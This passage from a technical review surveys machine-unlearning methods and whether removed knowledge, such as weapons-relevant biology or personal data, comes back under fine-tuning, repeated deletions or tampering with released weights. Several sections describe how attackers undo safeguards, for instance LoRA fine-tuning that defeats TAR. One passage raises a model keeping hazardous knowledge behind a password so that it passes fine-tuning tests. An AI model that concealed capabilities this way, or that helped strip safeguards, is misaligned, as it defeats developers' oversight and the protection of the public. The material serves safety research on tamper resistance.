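If the angle is at or above the threshold, the method uses g_R unchanged. Miao and colleagues allow thresholds of up to 90 degrees. They also group the forget examples by how confident the model is about each one and unlearn the easier groups first.

To use the correction in later training, a developer would replace g_R with the new task's gradient, g_N. Suppose g_F is (1, 0) and g_N is (0.3, 1), so the angle between them is about 73 degrees, and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary step lowers the new task's loss by 0.109 but also lowers the forget-set loss by 0.03. With a threshold of 80 degrees, the correction gives the direction (−0.35, 0.5). The corrected step raises the forget-set loss by 0.035 but lowers the task's loss by only 0.04, so learning slows to little more than a third of its former speed.

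The correction doesn't always prevent recovery. If g_F were (0.1, 0), the angle would be the same, but the corrected direction would be (0.1, 0.5), and the step would still lower the forget-set loss slightly. The subtraction reverses the movement only when g_F is longer than the part of g_N that points the same way. Rescaling g_F before subtracting it would solve this in the example, but would interfere further with the new task.

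Miao and colleagues tested CUFG on image classifiers. After they unlearned a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images from a ResNet-18, the model still classified 93.5% of those images correctly, compared with 92.0% for the retrained reference and 98.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Without the division into easier and harder groups, CUFG's figure was 93.2%, so the gradient correction accounted for nearly all of the effect. The run took 5.4 minutes, compared with 4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments stopped when unlearning ended, so they don't show whether the forgetting would survive later fine-tuning or whether the correction would preserve it.

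MAAT uses a penalty on the weights instead of a correction to the gradients. Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *MAAT*, work with LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices whose product the model adds to its frozen original weights. They first teach the adapter a set of facts. MAAT then applies gradient ascent to the forget set, zeroes the parts of the adapter that respond most strongly to it, and subtracts a forget vector τ built from the highest-scoring parts. Finally, it repairs the model on the retain set. The repair loss includes the term

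w × max(0, cos(B, τ))

where B is one of the adapter's matrices and w sets the strength of the penalty. The term is positive when B points partly in the direction of τ and zero when the two are perpendicular or opposed. It discourages the repair from putting back what the previous stage took out.

Experiments with partial versions of MAAT show why a repair stage needs such a guard. On Llama 3.2-3B, a version that repaired the model only by matching its original output probabilities forgot 48% of the facts in the forget set and kept 83% of those in the retain set. A more thorough repair raised retention to 90% but lowered forgetting to 43%, even though it included a term that rewarded uncertainty on forget-set answers. The five-point fall in forgetting is small, since each percentage comes from 100 questions, but the model's answers on the forget set also had more words in common with the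 true ones.

The full method forgot 71% and retained 76%. It added the subtraction of τ and the penalty together, so Yagnik and colleagues did not measure what the penalty contributes alone. In their main experiments, they also did not fine-tune the finished model on a new task. The repair stage is the closest thing to later training in their work, and the developer decides how long it lasts.

The penalty has a weakness that could matter more in a long fine-tuning run, because a cosine measures direction and not length. Suppose an adapter matrix has length 1 and points along τ, so the cosine is 1. If training adds a perpendicular change of length 10, the cosine drops to about 0.1 while the component along τ stays the same. Fine-tuning could thus avoid most of the penalty without removing any forgotten knowledge. Penalising the length of the component along τ would fix this, but fine-tuning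 could still restore the facts through weight changes unrelated to τ.

### When one deletion undoes another

Deletion requests arrive over time, and each new unlearning run changes weights that earlier runs had set, so forgotten material can come back even if the developer never fine-tunes the model on a new task. Park, Shin and Woo (2026) call this forgetting reversal in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*.

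They trained a ResNet-18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and removed three classes in each of three successive phases. Each forget set was available only during its own phase. They tuned each method's settings in the first phase and then kept them fixed. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on new images of the three classes removed first and on the retained classes.

| Method | First three classes, after phase 1 | Same classes, after phase 2 | Retained classes, after phase 1 | Retained classes, after phase 3 |
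|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 0% | 77% | 77% |
| SCRUB | 1% | 2% | 77% | 78% |
| SalUn | 1% | 16% | 72% | 72% |
| Boundary shrinking | 13% | 45% | 63% | 52% |
| Gradient ascent | 16% | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 76% | 77% |

SalUn applies random relabelling but updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, while boundary shrinking relabels each image with its nearest wrong class. Park and colleagues propose SAFER. With gradient ascent, unlearning the second group of classes restored most of the accuracy on the first. The standard deviation between runs was 17 points, but gradient ascent did even worse on VGGFace2, a face dataset, where accuracy on the first three people rose from 36% to 92%. With SalUn, it rose from 1% to 38%.

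Park and colleagues attribute the reversal to shifting boundaries between classes, which can bring previously forgotten images back into the region where the model labels them correctly. Gradient ascent could cause this because making an image's true class less probable raises the model's scores for all the other classes, including those it has already forgotten. SAFER instead trains the model to spread its predictions for forget-set images over the retained classes and to give zero probability to every class forgotten so far. Each new deletion therefore also lowers the probabilities of previously forgotten classes. A second part of the method keeps the internal representations of each retained class close together and apart from those of other classes.

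Suppressing the forgotten classes was essential to SAFER. Park and colleagues score how closely a model's accuracy matches the retrained reference's, where 1 is a perfect match. After three phases on CIFAR-100, SAFER scored 0.998 with suppression and 0.39 without it.

SAFER's advantage is less clear when the material to forget doesn't correspond to a class. On MUFAC, a set of faces sorted into eight age groups, each phase removed 20 people, and the model still had to recognise the ages of everyone else. Accuracy on the first 20 people rose from 72% to 76% after the second phase, which Park and colleagues count as reversal. But the retrained reference model, which never trained on those people in either phase, fell from 74% to 62% on them, so a four-point rise is hard to distinguish from chance. MUFAC is also closer than CIFAR-100 to unlearning in language models, where developers usually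 want to remove particular facts and can't simply block an output label.

*CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers removed five ImageNet classes, one at a time. For each removal request, CATA returns to the original weights and fine-tunes the image encoder on the forget set for four passes. It reverses the sign of the resulting weight change, keeps only the largest components and stores this vector with those from earlier requests. It then combines all the stored vectors and adds 0.7 times the result to the original weights.

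The combination rule deals with conflicts between requests. For each weight, CATA adds up the stored changes to find their overall sign, discards any change with the opposite sign and averages the rest. If three requests would change a weight by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, the sum is positive, so CATA discards the −0.3 and uses 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.17. Ordinary averaging also weakens every request as more arrive, because each request's share of the average shrinks.

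With ordinary averaging on the smaller of two CLIP models, accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0%, then rose back to 16% after the fifth request. With CATA, accuracy on the first four classes stayed at 0% and the fifth ended at 2%. CATA's forgetting was more durable, but it lowered accuracy on retained classes from 59% to 54%, compared with 58% for ordinary averaging. On the larger model, accuracy on the fourth class rose from 0% to 8% when CATA removed the fifth. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the rise is four images.

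Gradient ascent behaved differently here than in the CIFAR-100 experiment. The four earlier classes stayed mostly forgotten on the smaller CLIP model, but accuracy on retained classes fell from 59% to 44%, and on the larger model it fell from 72% to 6%. Gradient ascent therefore does not always lead to reversal, but the absence of reversal may only mean that the model has lost too much else. Apparent reversal can also be misleading. With a method called LIP, accuracy on one forgotten class rose from 0% to 74% in a model that could recognise almost nothing else, probably because the damaged model gave most images that label rather than because it had relearned the class.

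Lin and colleagues summarise persistence as an average change in accuracy that counts further falls as well as recoveries, so a low score means stability but a high one could reflect either kind of change. After every new deletion, developers should also retest each earlier forget set separately, because testing only the latest one would miss a reversal of earlier forgetting.

For a language model with many deletion requests and fine-tuning jobs, a developer might combine CATA's rule with K-FADE's by adding one merged update to each fine-tuned model. Neither experiment covers that case. CATA rebuilds its model from the original weights at every request, so anything the model learned between requests would be lost unless the developer added it back.

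### Refreshing without the forget set

Rerunning unlearning, inserting forgetting steps and correcting gradients all require the developer to keep the forget set for as long as it wants to maintain the forgetting. If the set contains papers on pathogens, the main risk is that someone steals or misuses a convenient collection of hazardous material. If it contains personal data that someone has asked the developer to erase, keeping a copy may defeat the purpose of the request.

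A partially blind refresh avoids this by using only something the developer derived earlier from the forgotten examples, without the examples themselves. With K-FADE, for example, the developer can delete the forget set after the first run, keep the weight difference and re-apply it later. SAFER goes further in the setting Park and colleagues tested, because its later phases use only the new forget set, the retain set and a record of which classes to suppress.

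Deleting the examples still leaves sensitive material. Anyone with both the unlearned weights and the update can subtract the update from the weights to recover the base model, including its forgotten knowledge. CATA's stored vectors pose a similar risk because each is the reverse of a weight change that taught the model a forget set. Applying one with the opposite sign would strengthen that knowledge. CATA also depends on the original weights, which still contain everything the model was meant to forget. A developer would have to protect these files about as carefully as the data and get legal advice on whether keeping them is compatible with an erasure request.

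McKinney and colleagues designed K-FADE for developers who want to suppress unwanted outputs. They explicitly exclude cases where people withdraw their data, and they offer no formal guarantee that the method removes the data's influence.

A developer without the forget set also cannot write new paraphrases of the forgotten questions, recalculate g_F at the current weights or easily check whether the refresh worked. It could keep the test questions and store only hashes of the answers, which are scrambled codes that let a program check for an exact match without storing the answers in readable form. But someone could recover a short answer, such as a birth year, by trying every possibility, and the questions may reveal whom the data concerned. For personal data, periodic retraining avoids most of these compromises, since the developer needs the forget set only long enough to remove it from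 the corpus.

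## Why complete resistance to recovery remains an open problem

Taken literally, complete resistance to recovery is impossible for a useful model, because any model that can still learn can relearn the forgotten material from someone who has it. A more sensible standard is that forgetting is complete if fine-tuning brings the knowledge back no faster than the same fine-tuning would teach it to a reference model retrained without that material.

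Retraining without the forget set meets this standard by definition. The open problem is to meet it without retraining and to show that the result holds for untested fine-tuning runs. Even then, the protection may be modest, because if the reference model learns the material in an hour, an unlearned model can meet the standard by taking an hour too.

### What the reference model may already know

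A reference model retrained on only the retained data can sometimes answer questions about the forget set, because the retained data imply the answers. Suppose a developer deletes a document stating that an engineer works at a certain dam. If one retained document states that she shares an office with a colleague, and another states that he works at the dam, the reference model may still name her workplace. To remove that answer, the developer must either make the unlearned model less likely to give it than the reference model is, or delete the other documents too, along with the legitimate facts in them.

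In their August 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of training data. They ask whether dangerous capabilities could arise in the same way from documents that a filter had approved. Nobody yet knows how much data this would take, or whether larger models would need less.

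Capabilities raise a further problem because their boundaries are often unclear. TOFU's invented authors form a definite list, but the skills needed to attack a computer network overlap heavily with those needed to defend it. Two developers who draw the boundary differently would remove different documents and train different reference models. The same unlearned model could then meet the standard when compared with one reference model but not the other.

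### Recovery time and information

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the number of weight updates that a fine-tuning procedure needs to bring the loss on the target data down to a threshold:

recovery time = smallest t for which (expected loss after t updates) ≤ ε

A fine-tuning procedure specifies which weights can change, the optimiser, the step sizes and how the data is sampled. A guarantee of slow recovery must set a lower limit on the time needed to recover the unlearned knowledge under every procedure in a stated class, including the fastest.

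Rosati and colleagues prove that a lack of information about the answers doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them slowly, because the speed of recovery depends on how the model's outputs change as training moves the weights. A model that meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal has no information about the answers, but it could still learn them quickly.

One counterexample is a model with a single weight, a, that outputs aX. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is X. The developer releases the model with a = 0 and has never trained the weight on the target data. The output is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer, and the weight contains no information about the target data. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every output correct. Recovery is this fast because the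 input already contains the answer, and training only has to change the weight that multiplies it.

A version with two weights, which outputs abX, shows that models with the same information can have very different recovery times. At (a, b) = (0, 1), the output is always zero, and one gradient descent step of size 1 restores the right answers. At (0, 0), the output is also always zero, but the gradient is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them. Any lower bound on recovery time based on information alone would have to be the same for both models, so it could not exceed one step.

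In the examples above, someone trains directly on the target data. Removing information still protects independent facts against benign relearning, as Deeb and Roger assume in their test.

### A trace that hardly affects recovery

Rosati and colleagues use another small model to show that training order can change recovery time without changing the information in the weights. The model's output is a single number, θ, which starts at 0. The one training example to be forgotten has a label Y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. All the others have the label 0, and the loss is ½(θ − label)².

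Take 100 training steps of size 0.1, one for each example. Every step on an ordinary example multiplies θ by 0.9. If the special example comes last, it leaves θ at 0.1Y. If it comes first, 99 ordinary steps follow and reduce its trace to

0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 0.000003

In either case the sign of θ reveals Y exactly, so the weight still holds one full bit of information about the label.

Now fine-tune on the special example, again with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the distance between θ and Y by 0.9, and hence the loss by 0.81. To bring the loss down to 0.01, the model needs

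steps = ln(starting loss ÷ 0.01) ÷ −ln(0.81), rounded up

| Position of the special example | Size of its trace | Information about Y | Starting loss | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.405 | 18 |
| First | 0.000003 | 1 bit | 0.500 | 19 |
| Never used | 0 | 0 bits | 0.500 | 19 |

Moving the example from last to first in training shrinks its trace more than 30,000-fold but delays recovery by one step. The model trained on it first then takes as long to recover it as a model never trained on it, which meets the standard for resistance to recovery. But anyone who reads the model's weight can still work out the label, so the model would not satisfy a request to erase personal data.

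Experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, showed a similar tendency. Recovery was generally faster when the target data had come later in training.

Rosati and colleagues also removed a task from BERT-Tiny, another small language model. Recovery took 252 steps on average, compared with 75 for a model that had never learned the task, so the unlearned model seemed to exceed the standard comfortably. The comparison is imperfect because the model that had never learned the task was less accurate on the retained task. In a further run, rewriting the unlearned weights in an equivalent form that produced identical outputs cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. Recovery time therefore depends on the particular weights and training procedure as well as on what the model appears to know.

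### Why protection against some attacks doesn't cover others

SAM, ILU and TAR prepare a model for particular kinds of weight change. Each can slow recovery in the fine-tuning runs used in its design, but reliable protection depends on how quickly an attacker's most effective run could recover the unlearned knowledge, and no amount of testing can establish that.

In the two-weight model, ordinary gradient descent from (0, 0) never recovers the task. But if someone first changes both weights to 0.01, seven updates with step size 1 bring the loss below 0.01. A proof that the original weights permanently resist gradient descent would therefore not protect against even this small change.

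Larger defences have failed similarly. TAR, for example, fails against fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. A developer could add LoRA to TAR's simulated attacks, but other attacks would still be left out.

Casper and colleagues describe the same problem across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best resistance Casper and colleagues found in tests by other groups lasted only several hundred steps. Their estimate is based mostly on research up to 2025 and doesn't cover the newest methods. They also report that defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to considerably reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

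The review concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make doing so laborious. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a greater obstacle for some attackers, but how much this would slow them is unclear.

### Certified unlearning in continual learning

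Certified unlearning offers a mathematical guarantee that the unlearned model is close to the retrained reference. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extend it to continual learning, where a model learns one task after another and deletion requests can arrive at any time. After each round, the developer publishes a copy of the weights with random noise added. For every set O of possible weights, the guarantee requires

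P(published weights in O) ≤ e^ε × P(reference weights in O) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The reference here is a model trained on the remaining tasks only, with the same kind of noise added. Small values of ε and δ make the two models hard to tell apart.

This guarantee also covers later fine-tuning, because an outsider starts from the published weights and has no other access to the deleted data's influence on the model. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and a fine-tuning procedure restores the forgotten knowledge in the reference model within 100 steps half the time. The same procedure would then succeed on the published model between 45% and 55% of the time. The guarantee comes close to the standard for complete resistance and holds for any procedure the outsider chooses.

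The guarantee doesn't limit how quickly the reference model learns. If the reference needs only one step, as in the example with a single weight, the certified model would be almost as easy to retrain. The guarantee also covers only the influence of the deleted data, so facts stated or implied in the retained tasks can remain in the model.

The noise has to hide the difference between the unlearned model and the reference. The simplest method in the paper has no forgetting step and instead lets later tasks reduce the influence of older ones, then adds enough noise to hide what remains. This needs almost no storage, but it works poorly for recent tasks, whose influence is still large. In the scalar example, hiding a remaining influence of 0.1 would take far more noise than hiding one of 0.000003. A second method stores information about the curvature of the loss and uses it to calculate a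 closer approximation to the reference, so it needs less noise. Training that helps the model remember old tasks can also preserve more of the influence that a later deletion must hide.

The proofs rest on assumptions that would be hard to check for a large language model. The curvature of the loss must stay within known limits, and training and unlearning must both keep the weights within a fixed distance of their starting point. According to the paper, these conditions are reasonable for very wide networks. Developers would still have to establish the limits for their own model, and the required noise could ruin it. They would also have to keep the internal copy private, since it is carried into the next task without noise and has no guarantee.

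### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer that hasn't yet trained its model can filter the hazardous material out of the pretraining data. The resulting model is equivalent to the retrained reference, except for the effect of any hazardous documents the filter misses.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version passed flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which kept many of the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

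They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikitext didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the effect of Circuit Breakers on an unfiltered model. For a developer worried mainly about benign relearning, this is strong evidence for filtering.

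Rosati and colleagues found that, in shorter fine-tuning runs on the same models, the apparent advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse without any change in the models' released outputs. Missing information may therefore not explain the original result.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. Training on false information about the hazardous topics gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

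In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether forgetting steps during pretraining could add to the protection that filtering gives. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. The filter removed the documents that were most medical, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on documents from the most medical 5%. They measured recovery by how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

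| Model parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with forgetting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, recovery took 20 times as much text with forgetting steps as with filtering alone, with almost no change in general performance. If the filtered model is the reference, this far exceeds the standard that an unlearned model should recover no faster than the reference. But that was still 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. No method prevented recovery within the tested budget, and Glarou and Jaggi say they aim to make relearning harder rather than prevent it. They trained each model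 from a single random seed, and the trend with size may not continue in larger models or apply to hazardous knowledge.

The figures for filtering alone look far weaker than those of O'Brien and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers may take much less text than learning the answers to specialised factual questions. Recovery times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task was used to measure recovery.

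The results also depended on how the optimiser kept its running averages of recent gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for the forgetting steps. When both kinds of step shared the same averages, the models seemed to forget far more medicine, but nearly all of the extra forgetting vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps. Sharing also did much more damage to biology, the closest subject to medicine that the models were meant to keep. In one small model, biology loss rose by 25.60 with shared averages and by 0.57 with separate ones.

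### Moving the knowledge into removable experts

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, so it does not help a developer who already has a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into a part of the existing model and then removing that part. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

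REX adds eight new experts to every such layer. They begin as copies of the experts that are used much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and REX weakens the experts it copied. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the original experts and cannot pass through the new ones. Additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

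The original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 83.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Deleting the new experts left accuracy at 62.9%, so much of the hazardous knowledge had stayed outside the removable part. The round of RMU then lowered accuracy to 32.4%. Over the whole procedure, MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease, so the procedure did not cleanly separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

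Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed. In the headline result, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose only to 42.8%. But in that run they put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge that the training strengthened could collect in those experts and be deleted with them. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning, both for this procedure and for fine-tuning without the new experts.

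| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on the original model | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
| REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Someone who downloads a public version doesn't have the removable experts and can't put them back, so the middle row better shows what would happen after release. On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning restored 60% of the accuracy lost through REX, compared with 87% for RMU and 20% for REX when the experts stayed in place until fine-tuning ended. REX therefore protects best when the developer does the fine-tuning. A provider could keep the experts attached during a customer's fine-tuning job and delete them before serving the model.

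The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so these figures apply to ordinary customisation and don't show how well REX would withstand someone who fine-tunes it on hazardous papers. The provider must also guard the full version, because the unlearned Qwen3.5 model with its experts attached scored 80.8% on the biology questions, almost as high as the original.

### Whether a guarantee is possible

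Some researchers consider robustness to fine-tuning hopeless against an attacker who has the weights and reasonable resources. Attackers can vary the learning rate, the optimiser, the data and the choice of trainable weights, and in past tests even a modest effort to improve an attack has made it much more effective. Defenders can patch a failure only after someone finds it, which is too late for weights already published.

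Success in resisting fine-tuning could also make hidden knowledge harder to detect. If developers learned to block fine-tuning without removing hazardous knowledge, a model could still contain that knowledge behind a password and pass the fine-tuning tests that would now expose it.

Rosati and colleagues prove that no guarantee can be based only on the information in a released model, but they leave open other kinds of guarantee. They argue that unlearning and filtering can still slow an attack by other means. A valid guarantee would have to limit how much progress training could make throughout an attack, which would require limiting the step size and controlling how the model's gradients change as it learns. They cite earlier work that proves results of this kind under stated assumptions about the attack.

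The example with a single weight shows what such a limit could do. Recovery took one step because the step size was 1. If nobody could use a step size above 0.1, gradient descent would need 19 steps to bring the loss down to 0.01. More generally, suppose no update can move the weights by more than a distance r, and a score for the forgotten capability can rise by at most K for each unit of distance. Then

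number of updates ≥ (required rise in the score) ÷ (K × r)

With a required rise of 0.35, K = 1 and r = 0.001, an attacker would need at least 350 updates, whatever data they used. However, it is hard to prove a useful value of K for a large network over the whole region that training might reach. If the proven value were 1,000, the formula would guarantee only that the attacker needs at least one update.

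The two views differ less once it is clear who controls the training. A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce a maximum step size and a fixed number of updates, so a guarantee that depends on those limits could be useful in practice. Someone who downloads the weights can ignore both limits. A guarantee for public weights would have to cover every procedure that person could feasibly run, including changes to the weights before training begins. No existing method has a guarantee that does this and also ensures slow recovery.
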